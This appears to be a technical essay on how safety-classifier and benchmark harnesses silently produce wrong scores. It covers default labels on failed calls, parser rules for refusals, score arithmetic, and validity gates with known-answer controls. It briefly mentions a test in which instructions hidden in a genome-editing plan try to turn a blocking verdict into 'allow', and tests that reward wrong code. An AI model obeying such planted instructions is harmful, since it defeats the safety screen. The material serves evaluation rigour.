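| Prompts arrive empty, and the classifier labels empty text "safe" | 72% | 4% | Many identical inputs with identical classifier scores |
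| The harness cuts off the harmful part of 100 harmful prompts | 73% | 5% | Many inputs of exactly the same length |
| Calls fail, and the harness records "safe" | 72% | 4% | Verdicts with no reply stored beside them |
| Calls fail, and the harness records "harmful" | 92% | 24% | Verdicts with no reply stored beside them |
| The harness reads a fifth of the "not harmful" replies as "harmful" | 92% | 24% | Stored verdicts that contradict the replies |
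| One of five equal datasets has its labels reversed | 73% | 22% | One dataset with about 5% detection and 90% false alarms |
| All verdicts slip by one row in a shuffled file | about 47.5% | about 47.5% | Two nearly equal rates |
| All verdicts slip by one row in a file sorted by class | about 90% | about 5% | Misses and false alarms that make no sense on reading |
| The harness drops the 100 longest harmful prompts, of which the classifier would have caught 60 | 97.5% | 5% | 400 harmful prompts in the total instead of 500 |
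| The harness gives equal weight to a dataset of 400 harmful prompts (380 caught) and one of 100 (70 caught) | 82.5% | 5% | A different result when somebody recalculates from the counts |

Different faults can produce identical scores. Empty prompts and failed calls both give 72% and 4%, so an engineer can't identify the fault from the score. The engineer can identify it from the traces, but only if the harness has stored the exact input, raw reply, verdict and label for every item.

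### Faults before the verdict

Empty inputs usually come from mismatched field names. One dataset stores its text under "prompt" and another under "text", and code that reads "prompt" may substitute an empty string when that field is missing. The classifier then returns an ordinary verdict on an empty message.

Truncation does the most damage when the important part of a text is near the end. It can also remove the classifier's instructions if they come after the text, and the model may then have no indication that it should give a verdict.

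The table has no row for a wrong chat template because the effect varies so much between models. A chat template is the fixed arrangement of markers that shows a language model where each message begins and ends. A guard model given another model's template, or none, may write ordinary text instead of a verdict, or give less reliable verdicts. Differences in how software handles text can be just as damaging. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from LM Eval, a widely used open-source harness. Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a set of trivia questions with one software library and 0.070 with another, because the libraries differed in tokenization and text generation.

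A harness that calculates scores from logits can hide a template fault. The formula from *FlexGuard* compares the model's probabilities for "unsafe" and "safe" and ignores every other possible reply. If the wrong template leads the model to give "unsafe" a probability of 3 in a million and "safe" 1 in a million, the model would almost certainly have written something else, but the formula still returns 0.75 and the harness flags the prompt. The fault is visible in the sum of the two probabilities, which should be close to 1 but is only 4 in a million here.

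Generation settings can also stop a model before it reaches its answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark whose settings stop generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons in writing before it answers, and its first line break came during the reasoning, so its outputs were empty. Qwen3.6's score rose by 85.9 points after the researchers removed the stop setting, gave the model room to finish and stripped out the reasoning before looking for an answer. In a test of a safety classifier, each of those empty outputs would have received the default label.

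### Failed calls and the default label

When a call fails, the harness falls back on its default label. If a share f of calls fails at random, then

reported rate = (1 − f) × true rate + f × d,

where d is 0 if the default label is "safe" and 1 if it is "harmful".

Suppose 20% of the calls in the invented test fail, leaving real verdicts for 400 of the 500 harmful prompts and 400 of the 500 benign ones. Among these, the classifier catches 360 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 20 benign ones. If the harness records failed calls as "safe", the detection rate is 360/500, or 72%, and the false-alarm rate is 20/500, or 4%. If it records them as "harmful", the detection rate is 460/500, or 92%, and the false-alarm rate is 120/500, or 24%. Accuracy is 84% either way, because on a balanced test each default is right for half of the failed calls.

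A false-alarm rate of 24% would probably make somebody look for a fault, but many attack collections contain no benign prompts. On the 500 harmful prompts alone, the only figure is 92%, which looks like a 2-point improvement. It would be 95% if half of the calls failed and 100% if all of them did. Tests with only benign prompts, which developers use to check for excessive blocking, have the opposite weakness, because the "safe" default lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4%.

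Even a few failed calls matter when the true rate is very low. If a classifier has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 1% of calls fail, a harness that records the failures as "harmful" will report a rate of about 1.1%, eleven times too high. If it records them as "safe", it will report 0.099%, and nobody would notice the difference.

Either default can be sensible in a deployed system. An operator may prefer to block a request when the classifier doesn't respond, and a test of the whole system could reasonably copy that behaviour. But the resulting 92% would be the score of a system in which a fifth of the calls fail, and a poor measure of how well the classifier recognises harm.

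### When dropping failed items is safe

The alternative is to leave failed items out. The detection rate is then unbiased if, among harmful prompts, failures are unrelated to whether the classifier would have caught the prompt. The same condition applies to false alarms among benign prompts. A brief server outage meets this condition if the harness sends the prompts in random order, but if the harness sends them dataset by dataset, the outage may remove most of one dataset.

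Harmful and benign items can fail at different rates without biasing the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. But the difference changes the mix of harmful and benign items, which changes precision, accuracy and F1.

Failures often depend on the prompt. Long prompts are more likely to time out, and they may also be harder to classify. In the table's example, 100 long harmful prompts time out. The classifier would have caught only 60 of them but catches 390 of the other 400, so dropping the failures raises measured detection from 90% to 97.5%. Dropping failures can also lower the score. A company that hosts a model may filter out the most blatant requests before they reach the model. If the filter blocks 100 prompts that the classifier would have caught, the classifier catches 350 of the remaining 400, and measured detection falls to 87.5%.

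A team that doesn't know why its calls failed can still put limits on the error. If the classifier caught 360 of the 400 prompts it answered, it would have caught between 360 and 460 of all 500 in a complete run. These limits are the 72% and 92% that the two default labels give, so the team can calculate both and report the range. The range is only 2 points wide when 2% of calls are missing, but with 20% missing it is too wide to be of much use, and the team should rerun the test.

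### Three detection rates from one table

A model can also fail to give a verdict because it declines to. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe software that screens genome-editing plans. As a comparison for one part of it, they asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences, 482 of them toxins and 362 benign. The prompt asked for a verdict of "allow", "flag" or "refuse", and the last two counted as detecting a hazard. Two of the models often declined to give any verdict, which is different from answering "refuse".

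| Model | Sequences | Declined to engage | "Flag" or "refuse" | "Allow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 482 toxins | 0 | 0 | 482 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 362 benign | 0 | 1 | 361 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 482 toxins | 399 | 2 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 362 benign | 136 | 0 | 226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 482 toxins | 368 | 32 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 362 benign | 24 | 5 | 333 |

Each row adds up correctly. The detection rate depends on what the harness does with the third column.

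| A model that declines counts as | Sonnet 5, detection | Sonnet 5, false alarms | Opus 4.8, detection | Opus 4.8, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flagging the sequence | 401/482 = 83.2% | 136/362 = 37.6% | 400/482 = 83.0% | 29/362 = 8.0% |
| giving no answer, and the item drops out | 2/83 = 2.4% | 0/226 = 0% | 32/114 = 28.1% | 5/338 = 1.5% |
| allowing the sequence | 2/482 = 0.4% | 0/362 = 0% | 32/482 = 6.6% | 5/362 = 1.4% |

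Ali and colleagues report the first two versions, and the third follows from their counts. The second is their fixed scoring rule, which gives Sonnet 5 a detection rate of 2.4%. That rate covers only the 309 sequences the model did not refuse to judge. A deployed screen would also have to handle the other 535. If it blocked them, it would stop 83.2% of the toxins along with more than a third of the harmless sequences, but if it let them through, it would stop 0.4% of the toxins.

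The researchers caution that a refusal reflects the model's policy and does not show that the model has recognised a toxin. Still, Opus 4.8 declined 76% of the toxins and only 7% of the benign sequences, so a screen that blocked whatever it declined would work moderately well. Under every rule in the table, a small classifier trained for the purpose caught far more toxins than either model at the same false-alarm rate. For example, when the classifier and Opus 4.8 each wrongly flagged 8.0% of benign sequences, the classifier caught 98.8% of the toxins and Opus 4.8 caught 83.0%.

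### How the parser tells a refusal from a verdict

Refusal counts depend on a parser, the part of the harness that extracts a verdict from a reply. The parser published with *BioFirewall* works in four steps.

1. If the reply contains one of nine phrases, such as "I can't help" or "I won't", and has no opening curly bracket, the model has declined to engage.
2. Otherwise, the parser looks for structured data in curly brackets and reads the verdict from it.
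3. If that fails, it searches the reply for "refuse", "flag" and "allow", in that order, and takes the first one it finds.
4. If it finds none of them, it stores no verdict, and the scoring code counts the item as "not a hazard".

The wording of a reply can therefore change the result. "I can't help with this" removes a toxin from the calculation. "I am unable to evaluate this sequence" counts as a miss because it is not on the list of phrases and contains none of the three keywords. "I see no reason to refuse, so allow" counts as "refuse". Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the way they treat unreadable replies can lower the detection rate.

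A test harness may have failed this way in one case. In a June 2026 run, DeepSeek-v4-flash detected none of the toxins. In a later run on 200 sequences, it detected 54 of the 69 toxins for which it gave a verdict, or 78%. Ali and colleagues attribute the change to differences between model versions. But in another experiment dated the same day as the earlier run, the parser found no readable verdict in any of DeepSeek's six baseline replies. If the toxin replies had the same problem, the scoring code would have reported 0% however the model classified the sequences. Nobody can check this because the harness did not keep the raw replies.

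The later run has gaps too. The harness made only 141 of the 200 planned calls to DeepSeek, six of those produced errors, and the record contains no reason for the 59 missing calls. If the 31 unscored toxins counted as misses, detection would be 54% instead of 78%.

Raw replies can also show that a suspicious score did not come from a harness failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed all 482 toxins, and a harness whose calls failed and defaulted to "safe" would have reported the same result. The stored replies rule this out, because 826 of the 844 differed from one another and they discussed features of the particular sequence. The model often identified a real structural feature of the toxin but misclassified the protein as a harmless antimicrobial.

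### Faults after the verdict

A safety harness might accept the registered threshold of 0.62 but apply the default of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar fault in COMET, a program that scores machine translations. COMET accepted a setting as valid, but two of its models never received it and used the default. In the safety harness, this fault would raise both rates, and the stored results would contain flagged prompts with scores of 0.55.

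Reversed labels are easy to spot when they affect the whole test, since the example classifier would appear to catch 5% of harmful prompts and flag 90% of benign ones, but much harder to spot when they affect only one dataset out of five. A mistaken assumption about the layout of the answers has a similar effect. One LM Eval task uses BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes on which "unknown" is often the right answer. According to Zhao and colleagues, the code relied on the answers meaning "unknown" being at fixed positions in a list. On a version of the data with a different layout, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without any error message.

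Verdicts and labels can become misaligned when the harness keeps them in separate lists and removes a failed item from only one. If the file is shuffled, the harness then pairs each label with the verdict on an unrelated prompt, and the detection and false-positive rates both move to about 47.5%, the share of all prompts the classifier flags. If the file lists all the harmful prompts first, almost every harmful label is still paired with a verdict on a harmful prompt, so the headline figures barely change. The list of errors is nearly useless, however, because the classifier actually caught about nine in ten of the prompts listed as misses. A breakdown by type of harm is also unreliable unless the file groups the prompts by type.

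A harness can also fail at the last step, calculating the score. A function in Hugging Face's Evaluate library was supposed to compute intersection over union, which for a classifier is the number of correct flags divided by the total of correct flags, misses and false alarms. For the invented test, this is 450/525, or 85.7%. The function left out the false alarms, so it computed the detection rate instead, which is 450/500, or 90%. Zhao and colleagues report that the fault was discovered only when a user compared the output with another implementation.

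A harness can also report an average when it has no data. *BioFirewall* includes a test of whether instructions hidden in a plan can turn a blocking verdict into "allow". DeepSeek gave six unreadable replies, which left no valid cases, and the function that calculates the average returns 0.0 for an empty list. The results file therefore shows that DeepSeek changed its verdict in 0% of cases, which looks like perfect resistance to the attack. Ali and colleagues noticed this and report the result as not measured.

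### How common these faults are

Most of the cases from Zhao and colleagues come from a study of 57 evaluation harnesses on GitHub. They found the harnesses through a curated list and keyword searches, kept those with at least 500 stars and recent activity, and collected all 19,638 issues filed up to January 2026. Of these, 16,560 were about running evaluations. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 issues by hand. The team then adjusted a language model's instructions until its labels agreed well with the human ones, and used it to label the rest.

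The category closest to silent failure is "algorithmic error", in which the code runs but gives incorrect results. It accounts for 8.3% of the issues, or about 1,370. Of these, 43.3% (fewer than 4% of all the issues) arose in scoring individual items and another 11.0% in combining the scores. Missing features and poor documentation were far more common complaints.

It would be a mistake to conclude that wrong scores are rare. An issue exists only if somebody noticed a problem and reported it, and people notice a crash immediately. The study also counts issues without weighing how serious they are. Algorithmic errors made up their largest share in harnesses that test a single capability, a group that includes adversarial safety tests. (The text puts that share at 11.9% and the accompanying figure at 16.8%, but it is the highest of the four groups in both.)

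Only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) can report the uncertainty of a score, and a confidence interval does not protect against a harness fault. When failed calls reduce the measured detection rate from 90% to 72%, the 95% Wilson interval is 67.9% to 75.8%, well below the true rate.

Berriche and colleagues looked for faults themselves instead of relying on reports. They examined every stage of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in total, and ran 10 language models on them. Where possible, they changed one setting at a time and measured the effect. They found 15 kinds of failure, including these:

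| Stage | Failure | Affected | Largest effect | Median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Leaked formatting tokens | 4 of 10 models | 90.9 points | 81.3 points |
| Prompt | Template unsuited to the model | 1 of 10 models | 48 points | |
| Generation | Stop setting ends the output too early | 1 of 10 models | 85.9 points | |
| Generation | Problem with the token limit | 1 of 10 models | 81 points | |
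| Reading the answer | Different rules for extracting it | 8 of 10 models | 79.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Scoring | Wrong number of items in the denominator | 3 of 8 benchmarks | 99.8 points | |
| Averaging | Scoring by probabilities or by written answers | 8 of 10 models | 40.9 points | 2.8 points |

The effects of the two prompt failures are less certain than the rest, because they are measured as a gap between the affected model and its peers, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the models. These benchmarks also consist mostly of questions with a right answer, so the effect sizes may not carry over to safety classifiers.

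The researchers also checked the stored answers by having an automated system with web search examine 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. The system confirmed that 238 of the official answers (23.8%) were wrong. The error rate across all the questions is probably much lower, because these 998 were selected as suspicious.

For extraction rules, the median shift of 1.3 points is more worrying than the maximum of 79.7, because somebody will investigate a good model whose score drops that far. A shift of 1.3 points is about one standard error for a detection rate of 90% on 500 prompts, so it looks like chance, but it is enough to change which of two similar classifiers ranks first. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks through one harness with consistent settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark.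 The new rankings are not necessarily correct, because some of those settings were choices between reasonable options and the harness used a language model to judge the answers.

### Why faults that raise scores survive

In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) describe a harness of about 3,700 lines that they built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. Python code ran the evaluation, and Go code stored the results. A default value in one part hid the verdict that the other had calculated, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success.

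Neither unit tests, which check one component at a time, nor integration tests, which check components together, found the fault. Reading the output did not help, because it showed successes. A detailed examination of the database finally revealed the fault. This is one system, and the account is brief, but a safety harness could easily have the same weakness. If a backend leaves out the field that records whether the classifier flagged a prompt, every attack in the test will count as a miss if the client treats a missing field as "not flagged", or as a catch if it treats a missing field as "flagged".

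The second version would be more likely to go unnoticed. An engineer who expects 90% detection and sees 60% will read logs, inspect replies and probably find the fault, but is more likely to simply report a score of 94%. Gilda and Gilda suspected their harness when their score never rose above 90.5% of the best known one, but the cause turned out to be the language model, which always chose the same component for its solutions.

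Checking a harness more carefully when the score is low biases results even if nobody intends it. Suppose twenty teams test classifiers that all catch 90% of harmful prompts. Ten of the harnesses work correctly, five have a fault that adds 4 points, and five have one that subtracts 4. The average score is 90%. The five teams that see 86% look for a fault, and four find and fix it. Only one of the five teams that see 94% does the same. The average score is now 90.6%, and four of the five remaining faults raise the score. Label corrections are misleading for the same reason when reviewers check only the classifier's apparent errors.

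Two faults can also hide each other. If one fault adds 4 points and another subtracts 4, a harness reports the correct score of 90%, and nobody investigates. If somebody then fixes only the fault that subtracts points, the score rises to 94%, and the repair looks like a complete success even though the score is now 4 points too high.

The evidence for one-sided debugging in harnesses is mostly anecdotal. The ten categories that Zhao and colleagues use do not separate faults that raise scores from faults that lower them, but two of their examples fit the pattern. One leaves false alarms out of intersection over union, which can never lower the result. The other is a bug in LM Eval that gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model nearly perfect marks on every summarisation task in the LongBench benchmark, until a user compared them with published results. Such high marks for a small model should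 look suspicious, so faults that add only a few points are probably the most likely to last.

The "safe" default lowers the detection rate, which invites an investigation, but it also lowers the false-alarm rate, which looks like an improvement. A team mainly worried about blocking legitimate users may therefore overlook a fault that a team worried about missed attacks would find quickly.

Debugging bad results more carefully would make this bias worse, because it would remove even more of the faults that lower scores. A team needs checks that it runs the same way whether the score is good or bad, such as known-answer controls (items whose correct verdict is certain). It also needs to decide what counts as passing before it sees the score.

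## Setting validity gates before scoring

A validity gate is a check that a measurement must pass before anyone reports its score. The team fixes four things in advance: the quantity it will compute from the run, the pass mark, the results that depend on the gate, and what it will do if the run fails. In the invented test, the harness might have to find a readable verdict in at least 99% of the replies in each class. If the run fails this check, the team withholds both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

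A performance target, such as "at least 85% detection", also has a pass mark, but it applies to the classifier rather than the measurement. One way to tell a gate from a target is to consider replacing the classifier with a program that flags half of all prompts at random but always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. This program should pass every gate and miss the target, because a working harness can accurately measure its poor performance. If 85% detection were a gate, the team would treat every result below 85% as a failed measurement and publish only the good ones.

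Some studies have good reason to make a gate depend on performance. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which measures how consistent language models are, excludes a multiple-choice question if the model got the original version wrong. This makes sense for consistency, because the model then has no correct answer to maintain across versions of the question. In a test of a safety classifier, the same rule would exclude the harmful inputs that the classifier failed to flag.

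Gates are also required conditions, separate from the average score, so a strong result elsewhere can't make up for a failed gate. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) has four such gates, one of which requires more than 80% of the planned evidence.

A test with gates can therefore end in three ways, which *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) named before its main experiments. The result is a "pass" if the main predictions hold and a "clean negative" if the instrument worked but the predictions failed. Any other result is capped, and the report must name the gate responsible and explain what would lift the cap.

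### Seven gates and their pass marks

The table gives possible gates for the invented test of 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts.

| Gate | Pass mark | Reason for the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer controls | All 59 harmful and 59 benign controls get the expected verdict | A fault that affects 5% of either class has a 95% chance of showing up |
| Readable outputs | At least 99% of replies in each class | Unreadable replies can then move either rate by at most 1 point |
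| Missing calls | At most 1% in each class after retries | The same |
| Constant baselines | An always-safe program flags 0 of 500 and 0 of 500, an always-harmful one 500 of 500 and 500 of 500 | Any other count is an error |
| Shuffled labels | Detection and false-alarm rates differ by less than 10 points | About three standard errors |
| Edited inputs | Every edited text reaches the classifier as intended | The comparison is exact and costs almost nothing |
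| Automatic grader | At least 95 of 100 verdicts match human ones | Agreement is then well above chance, even after allowing for sampling error |

A known-answer control is a request whose correct verdict is certain, but a poor classifier can still get it wrong. To make the gate test only the harness, the team first sends each candidate control directly to the classifier, using the developer's own example code, and keeps only those it gets right. The harness then has to reproduce these verdicts. If it doesn't, the fault is in the harness.

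Stored replies also work as controls, because an engineer can write down in advance how the parser should read each one. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a framework for testing whether private text leaks from distributed language models, checks its evaluation code this way. Its tests give the code texts with a known number of wrong tokens and require it to return the exact count. The tests also remove, weaken or corrupt a required control and check that the code no longer reports a pass.

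**Readable outputs.** A reply is readable if the parser can assign it to one of the registered categories. Refusal is a registered category, so a model doesn't fail this gate by refusing often. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes what can happen without this gate. A program that automatically rewrote a judge's prompt replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, and the parser filled in a 3 for each one. Human scores were mostly close to 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program selected the broken prompt as the best candidate, and only a human reviewer noticed the mistake.

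The team should apply the gate to each class and dataset, because an overall share can hide a failure in one of them. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) reports a test on 50 security logs in which three kinds of attack scored 0%. It describes this result as consistent with a systematic parsing failure, although each kind had at most eight examples.

**Missing calls.** A missing verdict should not count as "safe". *HarnessSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, applies the same principle to attacks. It records that an attack never reached the agent only if its logs would have shown contact. If the log may be incomplete, the run is "execution-invalid" and gets no safety score. For a classifier, the two 1% limits in the table add up, so missing and unreadable verdicts together could move the detection rate by 2 percentage points. A team that wants to support a claimed false-alarm rate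 of 0.1% needs far stricter limits.

An engineer runs constant baselines by replacing the classifier with a program that always answers "safe" in the classifier's own format, and then with one that always answers "harmful". These runs reveal parsers that misread one of the verdicts and scoring code that drops items or uses the wrong total. They can't reveal reversed labels, because a program that flags nothing scores 0% either way.

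If the real classifier produces the same counts as one of these programs, somebody should read its replies before anyone reports the score. A match should not be an automatic failure, because the verdicts may be genuine, as Claude Haiku 4.5's were in the *BioFirewall* comparison.

For the shuffled-label check, the team randomly shuffles the labels before a trial run on 500 harmful and 500 benign calibration prompts. The shuffled labels carry no information about the prompts, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate should be nearly equal. With the invented classifier, both would be near 47.5%, and the standard error of their difference is 3.2 points. A gap of 40 points would mean that the labels are reaching the classifier, perhaps because the harness pastes the whole record, including the label, into the prompt. Shuffling the labels after the run takes less compute but tests only the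 scoring.

**Edited inputs.** Many safety tests modify prompts, for instance by translating them or wrapping them in a jailbreak. The harness should log a hash of the text the classifier received, and the team should compare it with the hash of the intended text. This would have caught the shortened texts in Leong's study. *LLM-Attack Suite* adds the reverse check, that changing text only the scorer receives must not change the predictions.

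**Agreement of an automatic grader with people.** The invented classifier returns a number, so its harness needs no grader. Other harnesses use a language model to interpret free-text answers, and that grader must itself be tested. If a person labels 100 of the same answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and agrees with it on 95, κ is about 0.9, as in the earlier example, but its 95% interval is roughly 0.78 to 0.96. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends reporting such intervals and repeating the comparison with reworded grading prompts.

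The choice of answers to check matters as much as the pass mark. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a manual review of 100 randomly chosen verdicts. It also recommends a second review focused on answers near the border between "safe" and "failed to refuse", since the failure rate depends mostly on those. A grader can match human verdicts on a hundred easy answers and still be unreliable on borderline ones. The agreement check also needs to be planned in advance. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) fixed the grader's prompt, the 60 answers to compare, the statistic and a reproducibility requirement before grading began.

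Gates can also cover how a study is conducted. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), the run stops if the number of models doesn't match the registered design, and the main calls can't begin until at least 24 hours after the lead researcher signs the plan.

### Five ways an audit went wrong

Some researchers check a benchmark by editing its items and seeing whether the score changes when it should. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran this kind of check on five safety benchmarks and recorded every fault they found in their own software. They used two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and 200 items per benchmark. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA, BBQ, ToxiGen (hate speech), CrowS-Pairs (sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped) and XSTest (whether models refuse harmless requests).

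They made three kinds of edits to each item. Format edits changed things like capital letters and the order of the answers, and semantic edits reworded the text. Attribute edits changed the property that the benchmark is about, for instance by making a toxic sentence harmless. Li and colleagues averaged the size of the resulting score changes and calculated

ratio = attribute effect / max(format effect, semantic effect, 0.01).

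Mistral's attribute effect on TruthfulQA was 1.000 and the larger of its wording and layout effects was 0.120, so its ratio was 8.33. A ratio above 1 means that the model's output changed more with the attribute than with the wording or layout. It doesn't show that the change was in the right direction.

The faults fall into five classes, the third of which has three forms.

| Class | Fault | Result |
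|---|---|---|
| F1: edits that change nothing | The scorer built its prompts with code that ignored a format edit | The edit failed to reach the scorer in 100% of cases on TruthfulQA and BBQ |
| F2: extraction faults | A search pattern had to find the answer in free text | Only 44% of Qwen's TruthfulQA replies were readable, and the other 56% counted as wrong |
| F3a: inverted convention | The software treated the more stereotyped sentence as the correct answer | Mistral's accuracy of 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs looked like excellent fairness but meant maximal stereotyping |
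| F3b: fixed answer order | The correct TruthfulQA answers always came first | Qwen scored a perfect 1.000 |
| F3c: cut-off probabilities | The scorer saw only the 50 likeliest next tokens, which usually included neither ToxiGen answer | Format and semantic effects of exactly zero |
| F4: broken pairing | The software resampled original and edited items separately | An interval 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5 |
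| F5: wrong kind of metric | One ratio served benchmarks with opposite designs | Qwen's attribute effect of 0.00 on BBQ could mean a broken benchmark or a fair model |

F1 shows why the check has to be run on the text that the scorer received. Li and colleagues had repaired an older piece of code that also built prompts. In a check of that code, only 0.2% of the format edits on TruthfulQA and 1.8% on BBQ had no effect, but the scorer used a different file, which nobody had repaired.

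Li and colleagues introduced F3c while fixing F1. They changed how the software scored ToxiGen, and the new code returned a probability of zero for both answers on most items, then defaulted to the more common label. They noticed only because they inspected the stored probabilities for each model and benchmark after a rerun.

The evidence is weaker for F4 than for the other classes. The wide interval comes from a third model that Li and colleagues later dropped, and they have no before-and-after comparison on the same data.

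### Six gates and ten pairs

Li and colleagues then defined six gates for each of the ten pairs of model and benchmark.

| Gate | Pass mark | State |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scorer's input unchanged, and at least 95% of replies are readable if a search pattern extracts the answers | Partly implemented |
| G2 | The score on unedited items beats a trivial baseline by at least two standard errors | Implemented |
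| G3 | The larger of the format and semantic effects is at least 0.02 | Implemented |
| G4 | Resampling keeps each item together with its edited versions | Implemented |
| G5 | The report states whether an attribute edit should change the answer on this benchmark | Proposed |
| G6 | Every repair to the scoring comes with an inspection of the outputs for each pair and a test that fails on the old fault | Proposed |

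G2 depends on how well the model did, which is acceptable here because the audit measures how the benchmark responds to edits. A model that is guessing can't show whether the benchmark responds. In a test of a safety classifier, G2 would be a performance target.

A program assigns each pair a status by working down a list of conditions and stopping at the first that applies.

| Step | Condition | Status | Pairs |
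|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The edits can't reach the text that the scorer reads | Ineligible | Both models on CrowS-Pairs |
| 2 | The pair fails G2, G3 or G4 | Failed | Qwen on BBQ, Mistral on XSTest |
| 3 | Nobody has validated the scorer | Scorer-unvalidated | Both models on ToxiGen, Qwen on XSTest |
| 4 | The ratio doesn't suit the benchmark | Ineligible | Mistral on BBQ |
| 5 | G5 or G6 is not yet in force | Exploratory | Both models on TruthfulQA |
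| 6 | All six gates are in force and the pair passes them | Confirmatory | None |

Of the ten pairs, three were ineligible, three were scorer-unvalidated, two failed, two were exploratory and none were confirmatory. Li and colleagues stress that the lack of confirmatory pairs follows from the procedure. G5 and G6 were only proposals, so step 5 stopped every pair that reached it, and no data could have produced a confirmatory result. Both TruthfulQA pairs had ratios with intervals entirely above 1, and under the published rules they would move to a higher category once the two gates are in force. The "0 out of 10" result is therefore not evidence that the benchmarks are invalid.

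The other totals depend partly on the order of the steps. Li and colleagues put step 2 before steps 3 and 4 because a failed numerical gate is the most specific result to report. But Qwen on BBQ also meets step 4's condition, and Mistral on XSTest also meets step 3's. If step 2 came after them, the same data would give four ineligible pairs, four scorer-unvalidated pairs and no failed pairs. The separate statuses are still more useful than a single "inconclusive" because each calls for a different response. For example, an unvalidated scorer needs a comparison with human labels, and an ineligible pair needs a different audit.

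### How many controls a gate needs

A gate with few controls can easily pass a faulty harness. A fault that affects a share p of items at random misses all n controls with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula behind the rule of three. With 50 controls, a fault that affects 5% of items has a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of missing them all. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 controls, or 299 if the fault affects only 1% of items.

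Only controls that would reveal the fault count towards the number in the formula. If the harness records failed calls as "safe", benign controls still get the expected verdict, so only the harmful ones can reveal the fault. A set of 25 harmful and 25 benign controls would then miss a fault that affects 5% of calls 28% of the time, which is why the minimum in the table of gates is 59 in each class. Controls also have to resemble the test items, because fifty short prompts can't reveal a fault that cuts off long ones, however often it occurs.

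A gate can also block a harness that works. For example, 1% of controls might go wrong for harmless reasons, such as classifier scores that are close to the threshold and vary slightly between runs.

| Controls | Failures allowed | A 5% fault goes unnoticed | A working harness passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 7.7% | 61% |
| 59 | 0 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |

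Adding controls without allowing any failures makes the gate better at finding faults but also more likely to block a sound run. A gate that allows two failures among 124 controls is good at finding faults and rarely blocks a sound run. The easier solution is to choose controls with scores far from the threshold, so that harmless failures hardly ever happen.

### Gates that almost nothing could pass

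Zhang (2026) learned the second lesson from two failed gates. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is about training language models to write code by rewarding them for programs that pass a set of tests. Some sets are leaky, meaning that wrong programs pass. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests, about three per task, and another with about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. To learn what the leaky tests rewarded, Zhang needed a reliable way to decide which accepted programs were wrong.

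The registered plan required a blind manual check of 24 such programs before the main runs. Zhang declared this gate void because 8 of the 24 verdicts depended on properties of the test suites, not on errors by the scoring code, which agreed with the official software on all 24. The gate wasn't designed to settle whether a program is wrong if it fails a faulty test. For one task, a later audit found that 48 of the 102 extra tests required incorrect answers because the reference solution they came from had a bug.

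The replacement gate used 20 programs that the method had labelled as wrong. Evidence overturned six of the labels, so the gate failed. Zhang then calculated from figures in the signed plan that the gate's chance of passing had been about 1% from the start, and recorded this as a design error. Project members may now sign a gate only if a published calculation shows that a correct instrument would pass it at least 80% of the time. Only the last row of the table above meets this rule.

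Zhang also stopped sampling and audited all 2,821 programs from the first model family that had been rewarded but failed the extra tests. The share verified as wrong fell from 68.8% under the first set of rules to 59.9% and finally to 47.6% as the rules were revised. The rules could only move programs out of the "wrong" category, so every revision weakened the paper's claim that leaky tests reward bad code. In the main comparison, models trained with the larger set of tests did 0.20 points better on held-out tasks, with an upper limit of 0.75 points, within the registered margin of 1.5. Zhang had no outcome data when the two gates failed, so neither failure could have been a reaction to a disappointing result.

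*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes a project that ended because it failed its validity gates. Zhu and Zhang wanted to use a language model to judge unfinished solutions to arithmetic problems. One gate required repeated rankings of four solutions to have a median correlation of at least 0.90, but the result was 0.400. In a second campaign, which used a different method, the judge ranked ten solutions in each of 100 requests and received the same requests the next day. The gate required 99% of the rankings to be the same, but only 78 of the 100 were.

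Zhu and Zhang published both failures without lowering the pass marks, and found that neither mark had been achievable. In the first campaign, the smallest difference between two solutions was typically about 3 in 10 billion, while the judge's scores typically moved by about 0.007 between repeats. In a simulation that averaged 500 readings for every score, which would take 748,000 calls, the gate failed in all 500 attempts. Rankings repeated on the same day agreed only about 80% of the time, so the passing of a day did not cause the second failure. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the project's calls would have exposed both problems.

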